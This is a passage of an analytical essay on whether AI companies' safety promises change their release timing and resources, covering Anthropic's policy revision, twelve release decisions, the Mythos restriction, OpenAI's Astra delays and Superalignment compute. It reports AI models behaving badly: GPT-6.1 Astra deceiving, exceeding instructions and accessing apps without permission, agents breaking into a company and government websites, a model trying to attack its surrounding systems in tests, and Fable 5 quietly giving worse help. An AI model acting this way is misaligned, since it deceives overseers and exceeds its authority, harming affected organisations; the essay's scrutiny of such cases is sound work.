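The revision also came at a convenient time for Anthropic. Under the old policy, if a model could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of AI pursuing its own aims. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that confidently ruling out that level of ability was getting harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. However, Anthropic had already published a report on whether Opus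 4.6 might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do even if the model fell below the threshold.

Nothing comparable seems to have happened among Anthropic's rivals that month. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which careful companies paused while careless ones went ahead, had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. If a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without proper safeguards, the 2024 exception would already have allowed Anthropic to respond, so it did not need a new policy to keep up.

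Karnofsky's defence relies more on other changes. He had always hoped that voluntary policies would lead to regulation, and he now thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely. Anthropic also found that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous costs or a pause. Both are serious reasons for a revision, but neither is the reason the company put first, which was about competitors.

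Companies rarely reconsider a promise until it is about to become a burden, so an honest company and a self-serving one would probably both have revised the policy at about this point. The timing therefore doesn't prove bad faith, but the replacement policy is more informative. An honest company worried only about reckless rivals could have kept the promise to pause and made the exception easier to use. Anthropic instead made going ahead the default, which also helps it when its rivals are no more reckless than it is. This is moderate evidence that the old promise had become too burdensome for reasons besides competition.

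OpenAI can't easily cite its rivals as a reason for leaving out its promise. The most important change among them since 2018 was that Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded with safety as its stated purpose, had caught up with OpenAI, and OpenAI had written the promise for almost exactly that situation. If OpenAI still means to keep the promise, it could say so by naming an outside judge and the evidence that would show Anthropic was close enough to AGI.

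## When models were released, held back or hurried

A promise about safety matters only if it can change what a company releases and when. Outsiders know when a model came out and what its maker said that day, but they rarely know when the company had planned to release it, so they usually can't tell whether it hurried or waited. For twelve decisions since 2022, company documents, executives' remarks or leaks from staff give at least some idea of the motive.

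| Date | Decision | Had a rival moved first? | Safety work | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic holds back the first Claude | No | More time for it | Unsure the model was safe, and did not want to start a race |
| Nov 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | No, but executives feared one would | No known change | A research preview to gather feedback |
| Mar 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 after a delay | No | Six months, partly spent improving the model | Wanted to reduce several risks, including a race |
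| Mar 2023 | Google opens its chatbot Bard to the public | Yes, ChatGPT | Faster reviews | An early experiment |
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | Google's conference was a day away | About a week of testing, according to staff | Did not cut corners |
| Jan 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini | Yes, DeepSeek's R1 | No known change | Would bring some releases forward |
| Jul 2025 | OpenAI delays an open model | Yes, Moonshot | More tests | Could not recall the model once it was out |
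| Dec 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | Yes, Google's Gemini 3 | No known change | Rivalry did not set the date |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | No | New safeguards before wider release | Too large a jump in capability |
| Jun 2026 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 | No | Government review | The administration had asked |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra | No | New safeguards and monitoring | Possibly critical hacking ability |
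| Sep 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Kept the model off the market | Fell short of its safety standard |

OpenAI dominates the list, partly because its employees have talked to journalists so often. A company whose employees talked less could rush every release without the public finding out. Companies also announce their own delays, but news of rushed testing nearly always comes from leaks, so the public record probably makes developers look more patient than they are.

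### The first chatbots

Speaking to the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 about Anthropic's six-month delay of the first Claude, Amodei mentioned doubts about the model's safety first, then the wish not to start a race. By February 2026 he was giving the race as the main reason. According to NDTV, he said on a podcast that an early release could have pressured other companies to launch models without proper checks. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive".

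In hindsight, Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot in 2022 was probably costly. But a costly signal has to look expensive when the company sends it, and nobody knew then what a chatbot was worth. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and its success surprised many of the people who had built it. Anthropic knowingly gave up a chance at some publicity for an untested product, a smaller sacrifice than the one Amodei describes now.

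OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The New York Times later reported that some OpenAI executives had feared a rival would upstage them by releasing a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. Thirteen days before the launch, they told staff to build one quickly on an older model. They also hoped to collect feedback that would improve GPT-4. No competitor had announced anything, so OpenAI was acting on what it expected its rivals to do. Some outsiders suspect that people at OpenAI had heard about Claude, Anthropic's unreleased model. If so, Claude helped start the race that Anthropic was trying to avoid, but nobody has documented that OpenAI knew about it.

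While OpenAI was hurrying ChatGPT out, it was holding back GPT-4, partly because it feared a race. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published with the model in March 2023, warned that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this concern as one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and "iteration" before the launch. The iteration presumably made GPT-4 a better product as well as a safer one.

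OpenAI also hired forecasters with good track records to predict how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of GPT-4's launch would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months, or launching more quietly than with GPT-3, would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI replied that it had learned from recent releases that quiet launches had limited effect when a capability was new and easy to use. It did not explain why it rejected the longer delay. The published summary gives no figures, so the benefit may have been small. Microsoft had also been running GPT-4 in its Bing search engine for five weeks by the time of the launch.

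Few other developers have tried to measure how much their own release would speed up the race, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing forecasts it didn't follow. The forecasts show that people at OpenAI saw the race as a serious danger, but they don't seem to have changed the release date. Something else mattered more when the company chose it.

Google's response to ChatGPT is a clearer case of a rival's move changing how a company handled safety. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal Google presentation that proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept when releasing AI, with a fast track for reviews. Google opened Bard to the public in March, and Bloomberg reported that some employees who had tested it had asked the company not to. The presentation and then the change of procedure followed ChatGPT's launch within four months, as would be expected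 if the launch had prompted them. Google's search business was at stake, and competition with China was not a factor.

Anthropic released Claude on the same day as GPT-4. Its models stayed somewhat behind the best public ones until March 2024, when it launched Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its competitors on most of the usual tests. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei now describes the advantage of running a race to the top from the frontier as "one lesson I've learned repeatedly". Anthropic had previously given up the lead to avoid a race, but it came to treat the lead as a means to safety. A company can hold either view sincerely, but only the second allows it to sell its best model as soon as that model is ready.

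### Shorter tests and late paperwork

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to finish their tests in about a week to meet a launch date the company's leaders had already chosen. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google.

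This is stronger evidence than two dates close together, because people inside the company described both the motive and the effect on testing. But they were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, since OpenAI had lost several of its leading safety researchers that May. A deadline can also shorten testing at a company with no rivals, but here the race explains why the deadline was that particular Monday. By waiting two more weeks, OpenAI would have lost a day of headlines and hardly any technical lead. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated August 8, twelve weeks after the launch.

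In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. That is plausible, since a computer can run in an afternoon what took a team weeks in 2022. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing, and automated tests seem unlikely to find problems that nobody has thought to look for.

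That same month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and wouldn't get one (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, labelling the early version experimental, and published its safety document about three weeks later. A missing or late report is poor evidence that a company skipped tests, because it may have tested thoroughly and been slow to write up the results. But it does stop outsiders from checking those tests when a warning would be most useful. OpenAI can publish on time when it wants to, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, whose *Safety overview* (2026) came out on the day of the launch.

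DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. A week later, Altman wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched o3-mini four days after that, but the launch was on schedule. Altman had said on January 17, before R1 came out, that the model would arrive in about two weeks. OpenAI may have brought other releases forward, but he didn't say which.

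The "code red" of December 2025 is better documented. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18 to excellent reviews. At the start of December, Altman sent staff a memo, which soon leaked, declaring a code red to improve ChatGPT and postponing advertising and several other projects. The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2 forward from later in December, and the company released it on December 11. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the extra resources had helped but were not why the model came out that week. OpenAI was responding to the race when it put off advertising revenue to catch up with a competitor. But the memo was about keeping ChatGPT's users, and there is no public evidence that the earlier release date shortened safety testing.

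### Why release dates cluster

Commentators often treat closely timed launches as proof of a race. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within the same hour. Both companies had reportedly planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time, and Anthropic moved its announcement 15 minutes earlier.

Some releases would cluster even if the companies ignored each other. Many of them receive each new generation of chips at about the same time and then train for a similar number of months. They like to announce things at conferences, which have fixed dates, and they avoid weekends and holidays. If five developers each released eight notable models a year, on days picked at random from 150 suitable ones, about four pairs of releases from different companies would fall on the same day by chance. There would be 640 such pairs, each with a 1 in 150 chance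 of sharing a date.

Releases that come shortly after a rival's would be even more common by chance. If each company again made eight releases, spread evenly over the year, about 46 percent of all releases would come within a week after a rival's. If a company that timed its launches to its rivals' launched within that week 70 percent of the time, one such launch would favour racing over coincidence by only about 1.5 to 1. Shared chip deliveries and conference seasons would weaken this evidence further, because they also bring launches closer together.

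Even deliberate timing may be harmless, because a company can finish its tests, hold the model and launch it on the morning of a competitor's event to take the attention. Anthropic's 15 minutes did not make anyone less safe. To show that the race is making AI more dangerous, an investigator would want a planned date written down before the rival's announcement, an earlier date chosen after it, and a testing schedule shortened as a result. No public case has all three. The GPT-5.2 case has the first two, if the leaks are right. The GPT-4o case has compressed testing and a rival's event, but no known earlier plan.

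Outsiders could also run a changed-premise test when a competitor announces a delay. A developer that shortens its tests only because competitors are close should then lengthen them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the "large increase in capabilities" had led it not to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Amodei now lists the decision among the choices that cost Anthropic money for the sake of safety.

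The main rival explanation is that Anthropic couldn't have served the model to everyone anyway. Richard Whaling, a researcher at a cybersecurity startup, told Fortune (2026) that he shared the company's worries about misuse but thought it lacked the computing power. *Release tension*, an article on the commercial side of such decisions, supports him, noting that Anthropic had begun limiting how much customers could use Claude at busy times and that it priced Mythos at five times the price of Opus 4.6, the company's best public model.

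Those facts affect how much the decision cost. If Mythos needed about five times as much computing power per answer and sold for five times as much, the company would earn the same from a chip running either model. A company with no idle chips would then lose little revenue by holding Mythos back, at least in the short run. It would also gain a reputation for having built something too powerful to sell, just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Release tension* adds that restricting the best models shifts power back to the companies that make them.

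Scarce computing power doesn't fully explain why Anthropic chose customers that maintained important software, though, since it could have sold access to the highest bidders instead. When Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, it told Fortune (2026) that new guardrails had made this possible. The guardrails were real, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that developers were furious to find that Fable 5 had been giving them worse help with AI research without notice. Anthropic quickly changed the model to refuse such requests openly or pass them to a weaker model.

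That restriction is a sensible precaution if AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous. It also keeps the most useful tool for building frontier models away from Anthropic's potential competitors, while Anthropic could go on using its own models internally.

The June release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, so its safeguards and its incentives changed at about the same time. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of Amodei's examples was a scheme, but he suspects that in several of them other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did. Anthropic probably did fear misuse, and scarce chips made it easier to act on that fear. Restricting Mythos would be stronger evidence of the fear if the company had had spare chips and a rival had been selling an equally good model. Nobody seems to have been selling anything comparable in April, and a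 company in the lead risks less by waiting.

Government pressure can produce a release that looks much the same. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, shortly after a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes a memo in which Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes a blog post in which OpenAI objected that such controls kept the best tools from people who needed them, and said it was cooperating to reach a wider release sooner. If OpenAI had talked about responsibility instead of objecting, outsiders might have given it credit for caution.

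### OpenAI waits

OpenAI had delayed a model for safety reasons before 2026, even as competitors pulled ahead. In July 2025, Altman indefinitely postponed the company's first open-weight language model in years (one whose weights anyone can download), a week before its planned release. In a post that AiNews quotes, he said that once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back". Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a powerful open model at about the same time. OpenAI released its model on August 5, after a delay of a few weeks.

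OpenAI delayed its open-source model indefinitely, although a simple account of the race would predict that it rushed. A rival's success can also make a company wait, if its own model would look weak in comparison. Aidan Clark, who led the project, called the model phenomenal in capability and said OpenAI wanted to be proud of it "along every axis", which includes performance as well as safety, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Safety, the reason OpenAI gave, was still a good reason to wait, because a company can fix a mistake in an ordinary model after launch but can't fix it in copies that people have already downloaded.

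The delay of GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of a developer slowing itself down. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI told Axios that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework, and would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as the framework required (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and was still holding back its largest planned run. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

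The extra work produced measurable results in tests that OpenAI designed and marked itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that gave models tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for help with hacking, up from 59 percent.

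OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the delay. Because it had never published a release date, outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. OpenAI also had reasons besides safety to wait. Its agents had just broken into another company, which exposed it to lawsuits and regulators' attention, and it was preparing to sell shares. Several senior safety staff had already left. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that he thought the effort was legitimate and that more researchers would have left without a pause.

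Marketing explains this delay less well than it explains the Mythos restriction. A company can get free advertising by announcing that its model is dangerously capable, without stopping a training run. Stopping a run also delays later models, which is a large loss for a company in a close contest. The written rule probably mattered too. OpenAI had defined the critical threshold years earlier, when reaching it was hypothetical, and it acted when it got there. But it announced in the same month that it was rewriting the framework.

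OpenAI then shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On September 28, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and more willing to exceed its instructions. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it showed high levels of deception and didn't check back for further directions.

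Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may not have cost OpenAI much. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and the smaller Sol and Luna models the week before, so it had new products to sell. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the successor, is dated November 17. Customers therefore waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved model, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched.

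Safety and self-interest also favored the same decision here. Businesses don't want an agent that lies to them and enters systems without permission, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have failed an ordinary quality check. The timing was also politically awkward, because OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorization, and its president was due at the White House the next day. The case is better evidence that OpenAI's alignment tests can stop a release than that OpenAI will accept a large loss for safety. That still matters, because with GPT-4o, OpenAI had apparently set the launch date first and made the tests fit around it.

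### Which rationales fit the record

Fear of China is the weakest explanation for the timing of these releases. Google and OpenAI hurried because of each other, and a Chinese company moved first in only two of the twelve cases. After one of them, Altman promised to speed up, but the only launch whose earlier planned date is known kept that date. In the other case, OpenAI slowed down. China may still influence how much these companies invest or what they ask of governments, but it doesn't seem to determine which week a model comes out.

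The replacement argument explains the timing of releases little better, since it gives a company no reason to go first. OpenAI launched ChatGPT to be first, before anyone else had a comparable product. There is no clear example of conditional restraint, because none of the delays followed a rival's delay.

The race to the top has more support. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, and in September OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or it may have arrived at the same policy alone, since by then its models had become dangerous in the same way and the government had started asking about releases. Anthropic's early restraint with Claude did not stop OpenAI's executives from hurrying ChatGPT out.

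Most of the hurried launches were due to ordinary commercial rivalry, and most of the long delays were due to worry about a specific danger. The same people can make both kinds of decision. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist wrote, three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The company released two more models that month and then paused training of its most advanced ones.

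The delays also weaken the claim that a company cannot slow down alone. OpenAI did so in August 2026 while Anthropic kept going, and it had a leading model again within a month. A year's delay could turn out differently, but none of these delays was close to that long. OpenAI's announcement on August 7 that it was slowing down was also a small test of whether Anthropic would change course when its closest rival did. In a 186-page report published a week later, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. One week is too short to expect a change of plan, but Anthropic's argument would have been the same if OpenAI had not slowed down.

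## How much money, staff and computing power went to safety

A developer sacrifices much less by delaying for a few weeks than by giving up a large share of its chips to safety research for years. If a company races in order to make AI safe, it should protect that research most carefully when competition tightens and every chip has another use. A sincere company might instead postpone the research, planning to build a lead first and then use it to work on safety. But outsiders can't tell such a plan from neglect until the company has the lead.

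### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI admitted it had no solution to the problem and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". According to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it never got anything close to that (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

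The team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request more between budgets, but Kahn's sources said senior executives routinely turned Superalignment down. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of OpenAI's computing power at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

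The promise was smaller and vaguer than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's supply was growing fast. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the end. If OpenAI had provided 5 percent of the 2023 amount each year while its total supply doubled annually, Superalignment's share of the total would have fallen from 5 percent in the first year to about 0.6 percent in the fourth.

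On that reading, a team with 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power in its first year got a fifth to two fifths of what OpenAI owed it. If OpenAI meant to deliver most of the chips in the fourth year, it had not yet broken the promise when it closed the team after ten months. But a company that intended to keep the promise had little reason to refuse requests from a team so far below its allowance.

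Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team of about 25 people and reassigned the remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Palazzolo reports in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that he also complained that the team had too little say over the company's work.

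Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They favoured testing the models OpenAI was building over theorizing about how to control future ones. This is a respectable approach to safety research, but they did not explain what had happened to the chips, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about them.

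Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence once Altman returned. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Neither explanation involves a rival company. Competition probably made the chips more valuable elsewhere in the company, since OpenAI was preparing in spring 2024 to launch GPT-4o ahead of Google, but nobody has produced a document in which executives weighed Superalignment's request against a competitor's progress. The episode is good evidence that safety research lost an internal contest for resources, but weaker evidence that the race was the cause.

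### OpenAI's safety teams after 2024

OpenAI folded Superalignment's work into its broader research (Goldman, 2024). More researchers left that summer, including the co-founder John Schulman (Fortune, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, estimated that about 30 people had once worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and that about 16 remained. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. His move fits Amodei's account of companies competing for recruits through their safety practices, though it left OpenAI with fewer people to improve its own practices.

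In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left at the same time. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had also disbanded its mission alignment team, which it had created in September 2024 and which had six or seven members. The company moved them to other jobs and made their leader its chief futurist.

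A company can close a safety team without cutting its safety work. Researchers spread through the company may see new models sooner and influence them more than a separate group could. By September 2026, OpenAI's safety systems group had enough influence that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the group's tests. But when a company disperses its safety staff, outsiders can no longer count them, and fewer people have the job of objecting to other teams' plans.

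### Papers, people and the cost of safeguards

Counting publications is the easiest way to compare companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 80 papers relevant to safe AI development between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorted the papers by approach, which shows what the companies chose to study. But a count gives a minor experiment the same weight as a major one. It also misses work that companies keep secret, sometimes for good reasons, such as to avoid teaching people how to get round their safeguards.

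Staff counts are harder to find. OpenAI's Superalignment team had 25 people, less than 4 percent of the company's more than 700 employees, but others at OpenAI also worked on safety, and the total depends on who is included. A company can also change its total quickly by moving people, as Anthropic did when it transferred staff to safety work in late 2026.

Headcounts are also becoming less informative. Anthropic says in its October 2026 prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If 100 people direct thousands of AI agents, the number of agents working on safety and the computing power they use matter more than how many of those people have safety in their job titles.

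Some companies have published the cost of particular safeguards, as OpenAI did with its 20 percent figure for monitoring. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons accounted for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. The percentages are shares of different things, so comparing them doesn't show which company cares more about safety.

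People also dispute what counts as safety. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Leike, published a way of training AI on human judgments of its behaviour. They did it as safety research, and OpenAI later used a version of the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. One can fairly argue that a model that follows instructions is safer than one that doesn't, but also that OpenAI would have paid for this work anyway and that it sped up the race.

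*Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that models' scores on many supposed safety tests rise as the models become generally more capable. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a bigger model.

Anyone estimating how dangerous AI is should count all work that makes it safer, whatever the motive. To judge a company's motives, it is better to count only work that customers and regulators wouldn't have made it do anyway. Superalignment was work of this kind in 2023, because no product needed a way to control superhuman AI, and OpenAI gave it too few resources. The monitoring that OpenAI added in 2026 is harder to interpret, because its agents had by then attacked another company and it needed better control over them to stay in business.

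### The AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison of the whole industry is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It organized the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. These are some of the results for five frontier developers:

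| Company | Overall, out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | D | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | F | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | F |

Anthropic came first in five of the six areas, which is consistent with its claim that it leads in order to raise standards. xAI did much worse, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. xAI may have more safety staff than the institute could see, because it didn't answer the survey, where it could easily have reported them.

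None of the indicators directly measures how much money, staff or computing power a company gives its own safety work. The technical research indicator tracks publications, which has the drawbacks described above. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it couldn't verify what companies told it and that it may undervalue what is hard to document, such as a company's culture. Spending on protecting model weights would best test companies' stated fear of China, but the institute couldn't assess that either.

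Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own views. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing the call it organized in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company that thinks it must build superintelligence before China does will lose marks for saying so. The large gap between Anthropic and xAI would probably remain with different indicators, but the smaller one between OpenAI and Google DeepMind might not.

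The institute concluded that the reassuring public messages of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This judgment covers several kinds of behaviour together and predates OpenAI's costly delay of August 2026.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing on October 26, 2026. American investors can sue a company over a serious falsehood or omission in a prospectus. The State of AI points out that talking about existential risk had been easy for Anthropic and useful for its brand, whereas a prospectus is a legal statement of what management thinks could go wrong.

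Anthropic warned in its filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that people inside the company shared this concern. According to Nolan, about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. Companies get into trouble for leaving risks out of filings, but very seldom for listing too many. The warning therefore required little of the company, though it shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the danger worth disclosing. The specific facts and plans in the filing are better evidence than the warning.

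EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* that Anthropic put off the main training of a new model to improve its defences against theft of the weights. A developer worried about China would do this, and the delay partly makes up for the looser security requirements in Anthropic's 2026 policy. But model weights are also Anthropic's most valuable property, and a purely commercial company would want to protect them from any thief. The length of the delay is stronger evidence than the reason for it, because a month is a lot to give up in a close race.

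Anthropic also warned that its safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth, and that its directors' duty to the public might conflict with shareholders' interests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing nevertheless downplays how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. If the company expected to make large sacrifices, it had a legal reason to say so prominently, but it also had a commercial reason to sound normal while it was selling shares. It may therefore not expect large sacrifices, or it may have played them down to appeal to investors.

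Mowshowitz says the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In November, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. The company was therefore telling investors that it had to use AI to speed up its research while its chief executive asked for a law to restrain the process.

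A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would both race and call for limits. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed that the rules it wants would apply to itself and could "slow our growth". Anthropic told investors about the race and its wish for limits in the same legal document, which makes it less likely that it was telling each audience what that audience wanted to hear.

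The prospectus also shows how much Anthropic has bet on growth. Fortune reported that an updated version, filed on November 2, listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Other reported figures cover different kinds of spending or come from different versions of the prospectus. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in leases, while EconoTimes gave $900.9 billion for all committed infrastructure spending when the shares began trading. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate it would take about 13 years to bring in $895 billion.

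These contracts don't show how much Anthropic will spend on safety, because the same chips can train a new model, test it or serve customers. But they do make slowing down more expensive, so a long contract for chips can work against a published promise to pause. Mowshowitz reports that when Nathan Calvin of Encode listed $500 billion in computing deals among his complaints, Amodei replied that the deals were ordinary business and came before his call to slow the industry. Amodei has a fair point about the dates, but he had said long before those deals that AI might end in catastrophe, and a company that thought it might need to stop would want contracts that allowed it to.

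### Money spent on going faster

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. For a team the size of Superalignment, that comes to $15 million a year, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

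Not all of this spending takes resources from safety. Safety researchers can use the same agents, and the public needs to know how quickly AI is taking over AI research. OpenAI can now estimate what its median researcher uses each day, though it never settled how to calculate the 20 percent it promised Superalignment in 2023. It could publish the daily figure separately for researchers working on safety and on capabilities. If the race made OpenAI cut back on safety, the gap between the two figures should widen when a rival catches up.

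Calvin's list also included Anthropic's heavy spending on accelerating research and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. Neither item shows what share of the work was about safety.

### Amount, share and authority

Suppose a developer raises its safety budget from $100 million to $600 million while its total spending grows from $1 billion to $30 billion. The developer can truthfully say that it spends six times as much on safety, and a critic can say just as truthfully that safety's share has fallen from 10 percent to 2 percent. The amount matters more for problems that don't grow with the company, such as inventing a method for detecting deception, while the share matters more for work that grows with every new model, such as testing and monitoring. The share is also a better guide to the company's priorities.

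A large amount of money may also go to something other than the main danger. Amodei cites Anthropic's contribution of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund as a sacrifice. At the April 2026 valuation of $800 billion, the gift would be worth about $40 billion, far more than any published safety budget. It reduces the owners' wealth, but it doesn't slow Anthropic's research or give anyone the power to stop that research.

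The amount or share of resources that a company gives to safety doesn't show whether its safety staff can change a decision. A small team that can block a release may prevent more harm than a large one that can only advise, if it has enough people and time to find the problem. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

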